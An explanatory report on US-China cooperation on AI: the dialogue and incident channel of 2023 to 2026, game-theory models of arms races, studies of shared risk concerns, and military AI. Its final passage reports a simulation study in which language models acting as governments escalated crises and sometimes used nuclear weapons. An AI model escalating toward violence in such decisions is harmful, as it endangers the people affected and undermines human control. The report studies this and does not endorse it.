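# Where the United States and China could cooperate on AI: arms races, terrorism and consumer safety

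## How Washington and Beijing came to discuss AI

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and each treats the other as its main rival in the field. Their governments began discussing the dangers AI poses to both countries in November 2023. The talks lapsed after one formal round in 2024 and resumed in 2026 under President Donald Trump. In September 2026 Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed on an official exchange about the risks and benefits of AI (the AI dialogue) and a direct line for the two governments to warn each other of serious AI incidents (the incident channel). Officials have published little about how either will work.

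The talks mostly concern *frontier models*, the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Training one takes a great deal of *compute*, the processing power used to train or run AI, which engineers often measure in total arithmetic operations. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights. A developer can keep the model closed by holding the weights on its own servers and selling access, or it can publish them. Anyone can download a model with *open weights*, run it and alter it, and the developer cannot undo the release. A *non-state actor* is a person or group not acting for a government, such as a terrorist network or a criminal gang. The term comes up often between Washington and Beijing because neither government wants such people to obtain a dangerous model, whichever country built it.

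### Two AI powers

Kyle Chan studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. In an interview before Trump's May 2026 trip to Beijing, published by Hass and Chan as *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, he said the two countries develop the world's most advanced AI systems and called the United States the "technological frontrunner". Washington protects that lead partly through export controls, which are government limits on sales abroad. The United States and its allies use them to keep advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Washington has also discouraged other countries from relying on Chinese AI hardware, such as Huawei's Ascend chips, by raising the risk of sanctions.

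The two countries also differ in how they release models. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American companies, sell closed models, while Beijing has made open ones part of its diplomacy, as Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and pitched it to the developing world as a way to share AI. Open models can also win over Western companies. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, an American company. Its head, Clement Delangue, told the United Nations Security Council that safeguards on closed American models had blocked his staff from using them to defend the company, so they used an open Chinese model instead.

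Both governments connect AI with national strength. In a June 2026 speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who later led the AI talks for Washington, named semiconductors and AI among the sources of national power and said the country must lead in each, according to Fox Business' *Bessent lays out 5 principles guiding Trump admin's approach to economic statecraft*. China also has an economic interest, and Roytburg listed looser chip controls among Xi's top aims for the September summit. Chan said Beijing was closely watching how American forces use AI in recent conflicts while speeding up its own military AI. Chan worried that both countries would rush the technology into operations at the expense of safety precautions and human oversight.

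The rivalry is so intense that each side has treated warnings about AI as a ploy to help the other. In September 2026 a researcher, Jacob Coxon, publicly quit Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Several heads of American AI companies then called for stricter regulation of frontier development. Trump dismissed the fears as a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China catch up. Chinese leaders and state-backed media called the warnings of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "fearmongering" meant to help the United States, as ChinaTechNews.com recounted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Within weeks, the two governments nevertheless agreed to talk.

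### Official contact, 2023 to 2026

The official talks on AI go back to November 2023, when Xi met Trump's predecessor, Joe Biden, in Woodside, California, near San Francisco. Fudan University, in Shanghai, traces them to the consensus the two presidents reached there.

Officials from the two countries followed this up by meeting in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI risk and safety. The American delegation came from the White House and the departments of State and Commerce, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024). China sent officials from its foreign ministry, its science, planning and industry ministries, its internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

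In November 2024 Biden and Xi met again in Lima, Peru, and said that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden left office two months later. No second round of the Geneva talks followed, and *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes the two years up to May 2026 as a freeze in direct engagement on AI safety.

Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026 ended the freeze. Four days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted that the White House, by contrast, had made no formal announcement, although Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed the plan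 in interviews. Bessent counted future talks on "AI protocols" among the three most important achievements of the trip.

The first of those talks took place in New York on 20 September 2026, during a round of trade negotiations. Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the negotiators did not discuss chip export controls and that Beijing did not say at the time whether it accepted the proposal. China's commerce ministry called the meeting a "first dialogue on AI", despite the earlier talks in Geneva. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the ministry's full phrase described it as the first under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism.

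The change of setting matters more than whether the talks were the "first". In Geneva, technology and national security specialists represented the United States. In New York, the senior officials who negotiate tariffs also handled AI. They have more authority and meet often, so a proposal can reach the presidents within days, as the alert system did. The drawback is that a trade dispute can now more easily disrupt the talks on AI.

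Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. He and Trump met in the Oval Office for about 90 minutes on the 24th, as Stan (2026) reported in *'Always under human control'*. According to China's account, Xi said the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, and Trump said they should "maintain dialogue and strengthen cooperation". Trump was cooler in a social media post that morning, promising to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and naming the Department of Justice as America's guardrail. The White House had not published its own account by the next morning, so China's account is the only source for the warmer remarks.

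The presidents met a third time on 19 November, for an hour, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). They should meet again in mid-December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, noted that the two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

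### Two texts of one agreement

The September summit produced no joint document on AI. The White House published a *Fact Sheet* (2026) late on 25 September, Washington time, and the Chinese government released its own list of outcomes the next day. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), published by Xinhua, contains the full Chinese list, on which AI is the seventh of eight items.

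| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Stage reached | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
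| Warning line | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such item; "AI" throughout |

The sentences match so closely that officials almost certainly drafted them together and then changed the nouns. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Researchers usually use the word only for a system far beyond human ability in nearly every field, so the American title could mislead a reader into thinking the dialogue covers only hypothetical machines. The White House announced in another *Fact Sheet* (2026) that Trump had signed an executive order on 29 September replacing the term "artificial intelligence".

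Beijing does not seem to have adopted the new name. On 23 October Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, still used the term "artificial intelligence", at least in the official English report, People's Daily's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). The mismatch probably does little harm in itself, but it suggests that each government wrote its text with a home audience in mind.

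More seriously, neither government's version defined what counted as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what kinds of notification each side would give the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts valued the working groups set up there as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

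The two governments also differ over where the talks should lead. Wang said in October that the countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards". Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, had already written that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", in a post that Stan (2026) quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Washington sees the dialogue as an arrangement between two rivals, while Beijing would like it to start a wider process in which China helps to write the rules.

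### The exchange promised for November

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. A week later, the talks were still pending, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

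The presidents met on the 19th. No English-language report up to early December shows that officials have held a separate, formal session of the AI dialogue since the leaders agreed on it, either before or after the summit. Such a session would have had an agenda and technical staff on both sides, like the one in Geneva. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may count the presidents' own conversation as the exchange, since neither text specified who had to attend.

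### Unofficial talks

Diplomats call talks between governments Track I. *Track II* means unofficial talks between experts from two countries, often with their governments' knowledge. The participants are typically scholars, retired officials and former military officers, and talks on AI also include people who build AI systems. They speak for themselves and usually agree not to quote one another in public. Many of them brief their governments afterwards. This lets a government learn how the other side might react to an idea without having proposed it, and drop the idea without consequences if the reaction is bad.

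Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, in Beijing, have run such a series on AI and national security since 2019. It began four years before the two governments first agreed to talk about AI, and it outlasted the freeze that followed Geneva. Both institutions also do public work. Since the May summit, Tsinghua's centre has published a study, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. In October 2026 Brookings hosted a discussion of practical steps for the official dialogue, which China Daily covered in *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

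It is hard to tell from outside how much of this reaches policy. Chan's interview recommended an emergency hotline for AI incidents shortly before the May summit, and Bessent made a similar proposal to He Lifeng in September. The interview may have influenced him, but he may equally have got the idea elsewhere, since anyone who remembers the Cold War readily thinks of a hotline. Track II participants also cannot commit their governments to anything, and the Chinese participants, many of whom work at institutions close to the state, may have little room to depart from the official line.

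### Four forms of cooperation

"Cooperation on AI" can mean very different things, and some of them ask much more of a rival than others.

The least demanding form of cooperation is *parallel action*, in which each government takes a similar step at home for its own reasons and owes the other nothing. For example, both might require their companies to stop models from helping to make biological weapons. If Beijing then enforced its rule badly, it would not be breaking a promise to Washington, and Washington would still have good reason to keep its own rule. Parallel action doesn't require the governments to share secrets, but it cannot close the gaps between two sets of rules that nobody has compared.

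*Information exchange* goes a step further, because each side tells the other something it would not otherwise know. The incident channel and Bessent's plan to compare testing practices are both examples. Chan suggested that the two countries also share limited information on attempts to misuse AI: examples of prompts and outputs, patterns of behaviour, suspected aims and the kinds of people behind them. Chinese and American police already do something comparable with narcotics. According to the Chinese list of September outcomes, they have jointly solved several cases and caught dozens of suspects. The risk is that a competitor can learn something about a model from a warning that it has misbehaved, or work out which attacks the sender is able to detect from a sample of blocked prompts.

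Under *reciprocal restraint*, each side gives up something it would otherwise do, on condition that the other does the same. Amodei proposed this kind of arrangement to the Security Council in September. It would start with a ban that every country could accept, on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build systems for governments to check one another's compliance. Verification is the hard part. Neither side can safely rely on the other's word, because a state that secretly breaks the agreement gains an advantage over one that keeps it. Chan judged that neither country would yet accept binding limits on its military use of AI. The Lima and Shenzhen statements are promises of restraint, but neither came with a published means of verification.

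*Common standards* are shared definitions, tests or thresholds, which need not be binding or forbid anything. Chan's version is a set of voluntary guidelines for releasing frontier models, with agreed guardrails on cyber, chemical and biological assistance and a shared list of high-risk uses. The aim is to prevent safety arbitrage, in which someone who wants to do harm picks the model, supplier or country with the weakest safeguards. For example, if American models refuse to help with an attack, the attacker can use a Chinese model that doesn't refuse, and vice versa.

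A single arrangement can, and sometimes must, combine several of these forms. The incident channel is an exchange of information, but it will work only if both governments roughly agree on what counts as an incident. Otherwise, one may expect a warning that the other doesn't think it has to give.

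## When rivals gain from working together

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The two countries were aiming nuclear weapons at each other, but an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so the United States benefited from better Soviet safeguards. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, who recount the case in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), add that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons.

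Rivals can both benefit from working together unless one side's gain is always the other's loss. The United States and China can't both be first in AI, just as two candidates can't both win the same office. But if someone used AI to start an epidemic, it would harm both countries, whichever was ahead. Both can gain by working together to prevent that while still competing for the lead.

Even so, rivals often fail to agree on things that would benefit both. Each may fear that the other will cheat, or object to the other gaining more. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when these worries are enough to prevent a deal.

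### The temptation to cheat

The best-known model of failed cooperation is the *prisoner's dilemma*. Police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each the same deal. Whatever the other does, a suspect gets a shorter sentence by confessing, but if both confess, both serve longer than if both had kept quiet. Between states, *cooperating* usually means keeping an agreement and *defecting* means breaking it. The table shows what one player gets from each outcome (higher is better) in this game and in the *stag hunt*, where the main obstacle to cooperation is fear that the other player will defect rather than the temptation to defect.

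| Outcome for one player | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (R, the reward) | 3 | 4 |
| It defects, the other cooperates (T, the temptation) | 5 | 3 |
| Both defect (P, the punishment) | 1 | 3 |
| It cooperates, the other defects (S, the sucker's payoff) | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, the player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

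*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI models, applies this game to lethal autonomous weapons. Two powers could both accept limits that each can verify the other is keeping, and stay roughly equal in military strength. But each would do best by building the weapons while the other held back, and worst by holding back alone. So both build them and end up with an expensive arms race and a constant risk of misfires.

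The outlook improves if the players expect to meet again. Suppose that each cooperates until the other defects, and then never cooperates again. Let δ, the *discount factor*, be the weight that a player puts on the next round compared with the present one. It runs from 0 (the future does not matter) to 1 (the future matters as much as today). Keeping the agreement for ever is then worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

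Cheating brings T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation lasts if keeping the agreement is worth at least as much:

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs in the table, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At 0.5, keeping the agreement and cheating are both worth 6. At 0.8, keeping the agreement is worth 15 and cheating is worth 9.

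The discount factor combines a government's patience with the chance that there will be a next round. If a government values next year at 90% of this year, but sees a 50% chance that the arrangement will survive until then, its discount factor is 0.45 and it gains more by cheating. Governments have good reason to doubt that arrangements on AI will last, since the Geneva talks lapsed after a single round.

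Slow detection makes cooperation harder still. If a cheat collects the temptation payoff for n rounds before the other side responds, the condition becomes δⁿ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). For n = 4, the discount factor must be at least 0.84 instead of 0.5. A government that would honour an agreement with quick inspections might therefore break the same agreement if cheating took years to discover. This is the main reason verification matters so much in arms control.

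In theory, a fixed end date also undermines cooperation. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both sides cheat in it. They then have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People do not always follow this reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes an experiment from early 1950, in which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had two colleagues play a hundred rounds. In theory the players should have cheated in every round, but they did not.

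Under permanent punishment, one accident that looks like cheating would end cooperation for good. Under a milder rule, *tit for tat*, each player copies the other's last move, so a country that cheats can make amends. But a lighter punishment deters less, and with these payoffs tit for tat sustains cooperation only if the discount factor is at least two thirds. Neither rule helps if a single act of cheating can win a lead so large that the other side can no longer respond, which some people fear could happen in a race between AI developers.

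### The fear of being let down

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if both take part, and either can leave to catch a hare alone. In the encyclopedia's version, shown in the table, each hunter gets 4 if they catch the stag, a hunter who leaves for a hare gets 3, and one left hunting the stag alone gets 0. Leaving a partner who stays means getting 3 instead of 4, so once both hunters trust each other to stay, neither has a reason to leave.

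The hunters may still never start cooperating. If a hunter believes there is a probability p that the other will stay, hunting the stag is worth 4p on average, while the hare is worth 3 for certain. Cooperation is therefore the better choice only if p is above 75%. A hunter who knows nothing about the other and assumes even odds would expect only 2 from the stag, and would sensibly hunt the hare.

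Cooperation becomes easier if each side has more confidence in the other, for example through inspections or a record of kept promises. It also becomes easier if being let down does less harm. If a deserted hunter still got 2, hunting the stag would be worth 4p + 2(1 − p), and a confidence of just over 50% would be enough. This is a good reason to start with small steps that would do little harm if the other government failed to match them.

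In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, reassurance doesn't help, because a player who is certain that the other will cooperate still does better by cheating. So it matters which game the two governments are in, and that varies by subject. *GT-HarmBench* treats races for more capable AI as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that even a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, because the race endangers everyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise warns that AI itself could win the race.

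The disagreement is largely about what each government believes it would get by winning. A government that expects victory to bring lasting dominance will be tempted to defect, while one that expects to lose control of the technology will not. So the same race can be a prisoner's dilemma for one government and a stag hunt for the other.

Standard-setting often creates a third kind of game. Both countries may want to use the same format for labelling AI-generated images, but each would prefer the one its own companies already use. They may argue for years over which to choose, but once they have agreed, neither gains by switching to a format that nobody else can read, so the agreement needs little policing.

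### When the other side gains more

So far, each player has cared only about its own payoff. A government may also care about what its rival gains, because the rival could later use that gain against it. The political scientist Joseph Grieco made this argument in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), a critique of more optimistic theories about cooperation between states. The Open University's teaching material explains that a country might give up economic growth because its rival would grow faster, or turn down a gain in trade because it feared for its security.

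Suppose each country values a deal at its own gain minus k times its rival's gain. If k is 0, a country ignores its rival's gain, and if k is 1, it cares only about the difference between their gains. No deal can please both countries when k is 1, because whenever one gains more, the other gains less.

Suppose a deal is worth 4 to the United States and 6 to China, and k is 0.8 for both. The United States values the deal at 4 − 0.8 × 6 = −0.8 and refuses it, even though it would gain in absolute terms. China values it at 6 − 0.8 × 4 = 2.8 and would accept. If the deal were worth 5 to each, both would value it at 5 − 0.8 × 5 = 1 and accept. Both would accept any equal split as long as k is below 1. In general, a country accepts if its own gain divided by its rival's is greater than k, so the United States refuses the 4-and-6 deal once k exceeds two thirds.

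The formula is only a sketch, and small changes to it can change the result. If Washington subtracted 0.8 times the gap between the two gains, instead of 0.8 times the whole Chinese gain, it would value the deal at 2.4 and accept. Either version suggests evening out a lopsided deal. If Beijing gave up something worth 1 to each side on another subject, both would gain 5.

A country may also care more about its rival's gains on some subjects than on others. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, linked this concern to the constraints states face, whereas earlier work had generally traced the dispute to assumptions about what states want. On this view, both Washington and Beijing should have a high k for a technology that could decide a war and a much lower k for toy safety.

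*Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) found that concern about relative gains impedes cooperation between two states. This concern matters much less if the original game is not a prisoner's dilemma, and less still with more than two competitors, because two countries that cooperate can both pull ahead of the rest. Unfortunately, the United States and China are so far ahead of other countries in AI that their situation is close to the two-state case.

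Concern for relative gains can also turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. With k at 0.5, a hunter values the shared stag at 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 2. Deserting the partner is worth the full 3, because the partner gets nothing. Deserting is therefore the better choice even if the partner is sure to stay. With these payoffs, this happens whenever k is above 0.25, so reassurance is enough only between rivals who do not much want to see each other fail.

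Some political scientists dislike the contrast between absolute and relative gains. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) argues that any agreement that divides something is by nature about relative gains. It cites the 1993 border agreement between China and India, which reaffirmed a status quo that China had largely imposed. India still got less of the disputed land than it wanted, whatever goodwill followed.

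That objection applies well to disputes over markets or territory, but less well to preventing a disaster, where the two countries are not dividing anything. Suppose that preventing an AI-assisted epidemic is worth 5 to each country. The deal is then worth making for any k below 1. It also leaves both countries roughly where they were, with no new weapon or industry for the other to fear. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University made a similar point in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), suggesting that the two countries should see themselves as "co-risk bearers".

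But this works only if the two countries would share the loss fairly evenly. If the United States would lose 4 from the epidemic and China 6, the arithmetic is the same as for the lopsided deal, and a sufficiently hostile Washington would decline to help prevent it. In a milder form of this, a government might neglect a danger because it mostly threatens the other side. Uncertainty helps because nobody knows in advance which country a terrorist group will attack or where an epidemic will spread, so both countries have reason to count themselves among the likely victims.

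### What the two countries say they worry about

Diplomats can do little with a shared danger if only one government recognises it. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common concerns by reading what each country had written for its own audience. They collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. The set included laws and draft laws, government policies, technical standards, company white papers and the papers that companies publish with new models. Most dated from 2023 or later. The researchers left out international declarations, which governments write partly to please each other, as well as court rulings, think-tank reports and state or city policies.

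The researchers read each document line by line and picked out 430 passages, 241 Chinese and 189 American. They labelled each passage by the risk or the method of governance it discussed, using a list adapted from a Georgetown University database. Two of them then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each topic, and settled their differences by discussion. They rated overlap "strong" if most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" if there were also key differences, and "weak" if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

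| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and officials together |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) |
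| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data or compute; liability; pilot schemes |

On AI risks, the two countries agreed most about ordinary product quality. When they wrote about the gravest dangers, they often used similar words for different concerns. American documents discussed *uplift*, the extra ability to do harm that a person gains by using an AI system, for example in making a biological weapon. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models on hazardous chemicals, but it filed the subject under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. A 2024 draft of a Chinese safety standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft did not. American sources also expressed much more concern about AI that copies itself or escapes human control.

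The researchers recommended that the governments discuss testing for capabilities that threaten national security and keeping advanced AI from non-state actors. They wanted separate technical talks on standards, limited to commercial product safety. This division seems sensible, since it would let engineers make progress on reliability even if the more sensitive talks stalled.

The study has weaknesses. The team did not formally measure how consistently its members labelled the passages. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from a Biden order on AI that Trump revoked in January 2025. The results are best read as describing early 2024. The researchers also pointed out that the topics two countries agree on are not necessarily the ones most worth discussing. They may even be the ones the countries least need to discuss, since each is already dealing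 with them.

The gap on grave dangers has probably narrowed since. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) noted that in June 2026 the Trump administration issued an order and a memorandum on AI security that stressed cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and malicious use. At a Shanghai conference in July, Xi called for preventing "malicious uses", and the chair's statement urged cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorists and criminal networks. Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, considered misuse by non-state actors the clearest opening for early cooperation and thought the main obstacles were political rather than technical.

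### What rivals can safely share

Two governments may worry about the same danger but be unable to work on it together because the work would help the other side. Bucknall and colleagues examined this problem for technical AI safety research. They asked whether cooperation in a given area would push forward the most advanced AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give someone a chance to do harm, such as by planting a hidden flaw in shared software. They then rated four areas of research.

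| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Creates openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

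Protocols received the best ratings because they mostly document what both sides already know. They include a common definition of an AI incident, which the incident channel still lacks. If the ratings are right, the two governments could agree on a definition at very little risk.

Bucknall and colleagues next considered verification methods. Confirming how much compute a developer used, for instance, would not make anyone's AI better. But inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security systems, and a partner could build a secret weakness into a verification tool to fake compliance later. They suggested developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

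Cooperating on evaluations is riskier because a good test has to draw out a model's best performance, and a technique for doing that can also improve the model. Asking models to "think step by step", for example, helped evaluators and also made the models considerably better at many tasks. Tests for biological or cyber dangers may also reveal specialist knowledge about weapons or defences. Shared infrastructure, such as a jointly owned computing cluster, poses a further problem because a partner can use it for almost anything.

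These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. They cover only the risks of cooperation, so an area with minimal risk may also offer little benefit. They are also in some tension with the document study's advice to discuss tests for dangerous capabilities, and with Bessent's plan in November to exchange best practices for testing models. Saad Siddiqui helped lead both papers, so the tension is probably smaller than it looks. The governments could agree on which dangers every developer should test for and what result should stop a release, while keeping the test questions and techniques to themselves.

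### Four tests for a proposal

Taken together, the models and the two studies suggest four questions to ask about any proposed form of cooperation.

One test of whether rivals can cooperate on a problem is whether both would suffer if they did nothing. The more evenly the harm falls, the better a deal can withstand each country's concern that the other will gain more. By this test, preventing an AI-assisted epidemic is a good candidate for cooperation, because an epidemic could hurt both countries. Fixing a flaw found only in one country's military software is a poor candidate, since the other might prefer to exploit it.

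Cooperating can also reveal information to the other side. A list of forbidden uses reveals almost nothing, but an incident warning or a joint test can reveal a good deal. The two countries can often narrow a proposal so that they reveal less, for example by sharing the subjects of a test but not its questions.

Cooperation can also depend on whether each government can tell if the other is complying. This matters most where the temptation to cheat is strong, because slower detection makes cheating more attractive. Sun named verification and the difficulty of mutual transparency among the obstacles to deeper military cooperation, and advised starting in less sensitive areas. Checking compliance matters less for a shared technical format, which nobody gains by abandoning, or for a step that each country would take anyway.

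Finally, a proposal may shift trade from one country to the other. Camp and Bachman of Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, warned in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) that any dialogue would have to coexist with growing competition between the two AI industries. Even a routine technical standard can favour the companies that wrote it. Bucknall and colleagues cite standards that Chinese participants pushed through an international body and that China then enforced on foreign companies, although they consider such misuse the exception. Higher commercial stakes make it more likely that a safety rule will look like protectionism, or that a dispute over something else, such as chips, will halt the talks. Product standards face this problem more than most proposals, even though products on sale are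 unusually easy to check because anyone can buy and test them.

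## Keeping humans in charge of military decisions

It is much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on military AI than on cars or toys. Each country wants better weapons than the other, both keep the details secret, and inspectors can't buy the weapons to test them. Yet both would suffer if a faulty system started a war that neither wanted. Their leaders have therefore talked more about keeping people in control of weapons than about limiting them.

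Armed forces use AI to sort intelligence, suggest targets, plan operations and steer drones. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) includes the United Nations definition of an *autonomous weapon* as one that identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Other systems only give advice, but an officer with a minute to act may have little choice except to follow it.

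### How fear leads to untested weapons

The two countries could rush AI into military use at the expense of safety, as Chan feared, even if neither wanted a race. Suppose each side can either test a new system fully or rush it into service. A side gains 1 point if it is ahead and loses 6 if it is behind. Each rushed system also takes an average of 2 points from each side, because it may cause an accident that drags both into a fight. The table shows one side's total score (the numbers are only an illustration).

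| | The other side tests | The other side rushes |
|---|---|---|
| It tests | 0 | −8 |
| It rushes | −1 | −4 |

If the other side tests, testing is better. If the other side rushes, rushing is better. This is a stag hunt, so the outcome depends on what each side expects. Let q be the chance that the other side is rushing, a the value of being ahead, b the cost of being behind and c the expected harm from one rushed system. Testing is the better choice only if

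q < (c − a)/(b − a).

Here the threshold is (2 − 1)/(6 − 1), or 20%. A general who sees more than a 20% chance that the rival is skipping tests should skip them too, and the rival's generals will reason the same way.

Better knowledge of the dangers can slow the race even without an agreement. If both sides learned that the expected harm from a rushed system was 4 rather than 2, each would keep testing unless it thought the other was more than 60% likely to rush. But if being ahead were worth 3 and the expected harm were still 2, each would rush whatever the other did, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

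Both governments have avoided even mild commitments. Neither signed a declaration on responsible use at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed it. Li Chijiang, who led the Chinese delegation, said that China would not enter an AI arms race but would continue to "advance military intelligentization", its term for building AI into its forces. Jin Liang, a writer for the state-run Beijing Daily, said one reason both countries declined was that each feared the other would break rules that nobody could verify.

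### How machines could make a crisis worse

A ship's captain who sees something strange on the radar can hold fire and ask headquarters. Automatic systems on two opposing ships might react to each other several times before either captain understood what was happening. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, describes a wargame in which players commanded partly autonomous forces in a confrontation in East Asia. The speed of the machines led to escalation that the players had not intended.

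The players also gave their machines more or less freedom as a way of showing resolve. This is risky because the other side may not notice the signal or may mistake it for preparation to attack. Wong and colleagues thought that machines might be worse than people at reading signals, especially signs that an opponent wanted to back down. One wargame can show that such a spiral is possible, but not how likely it is.

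Machines also make mistakes that people sometimes catch. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had time to think and was willing to doubt the system. He judged that a real attack would involve far more missiles and reported a false alarm. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the warning.

Other operators have had less time. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the crew, who had about a minute to decide whether to fire, didn't correct the mistake.

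*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a machine too much. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested it on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to say whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those who knew a little relied on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among people with more experience. The results suggest that a short introduction to AI could make an operator worse at supervising it, though they may not carry over to trained officers because the participants were members of the public.

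Researchers have also let language models play the part of governments. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had each of five models control eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each country could choose among 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The simulations began with a calm situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated at first, and none significantly calmed the situation over the 14 days. In rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

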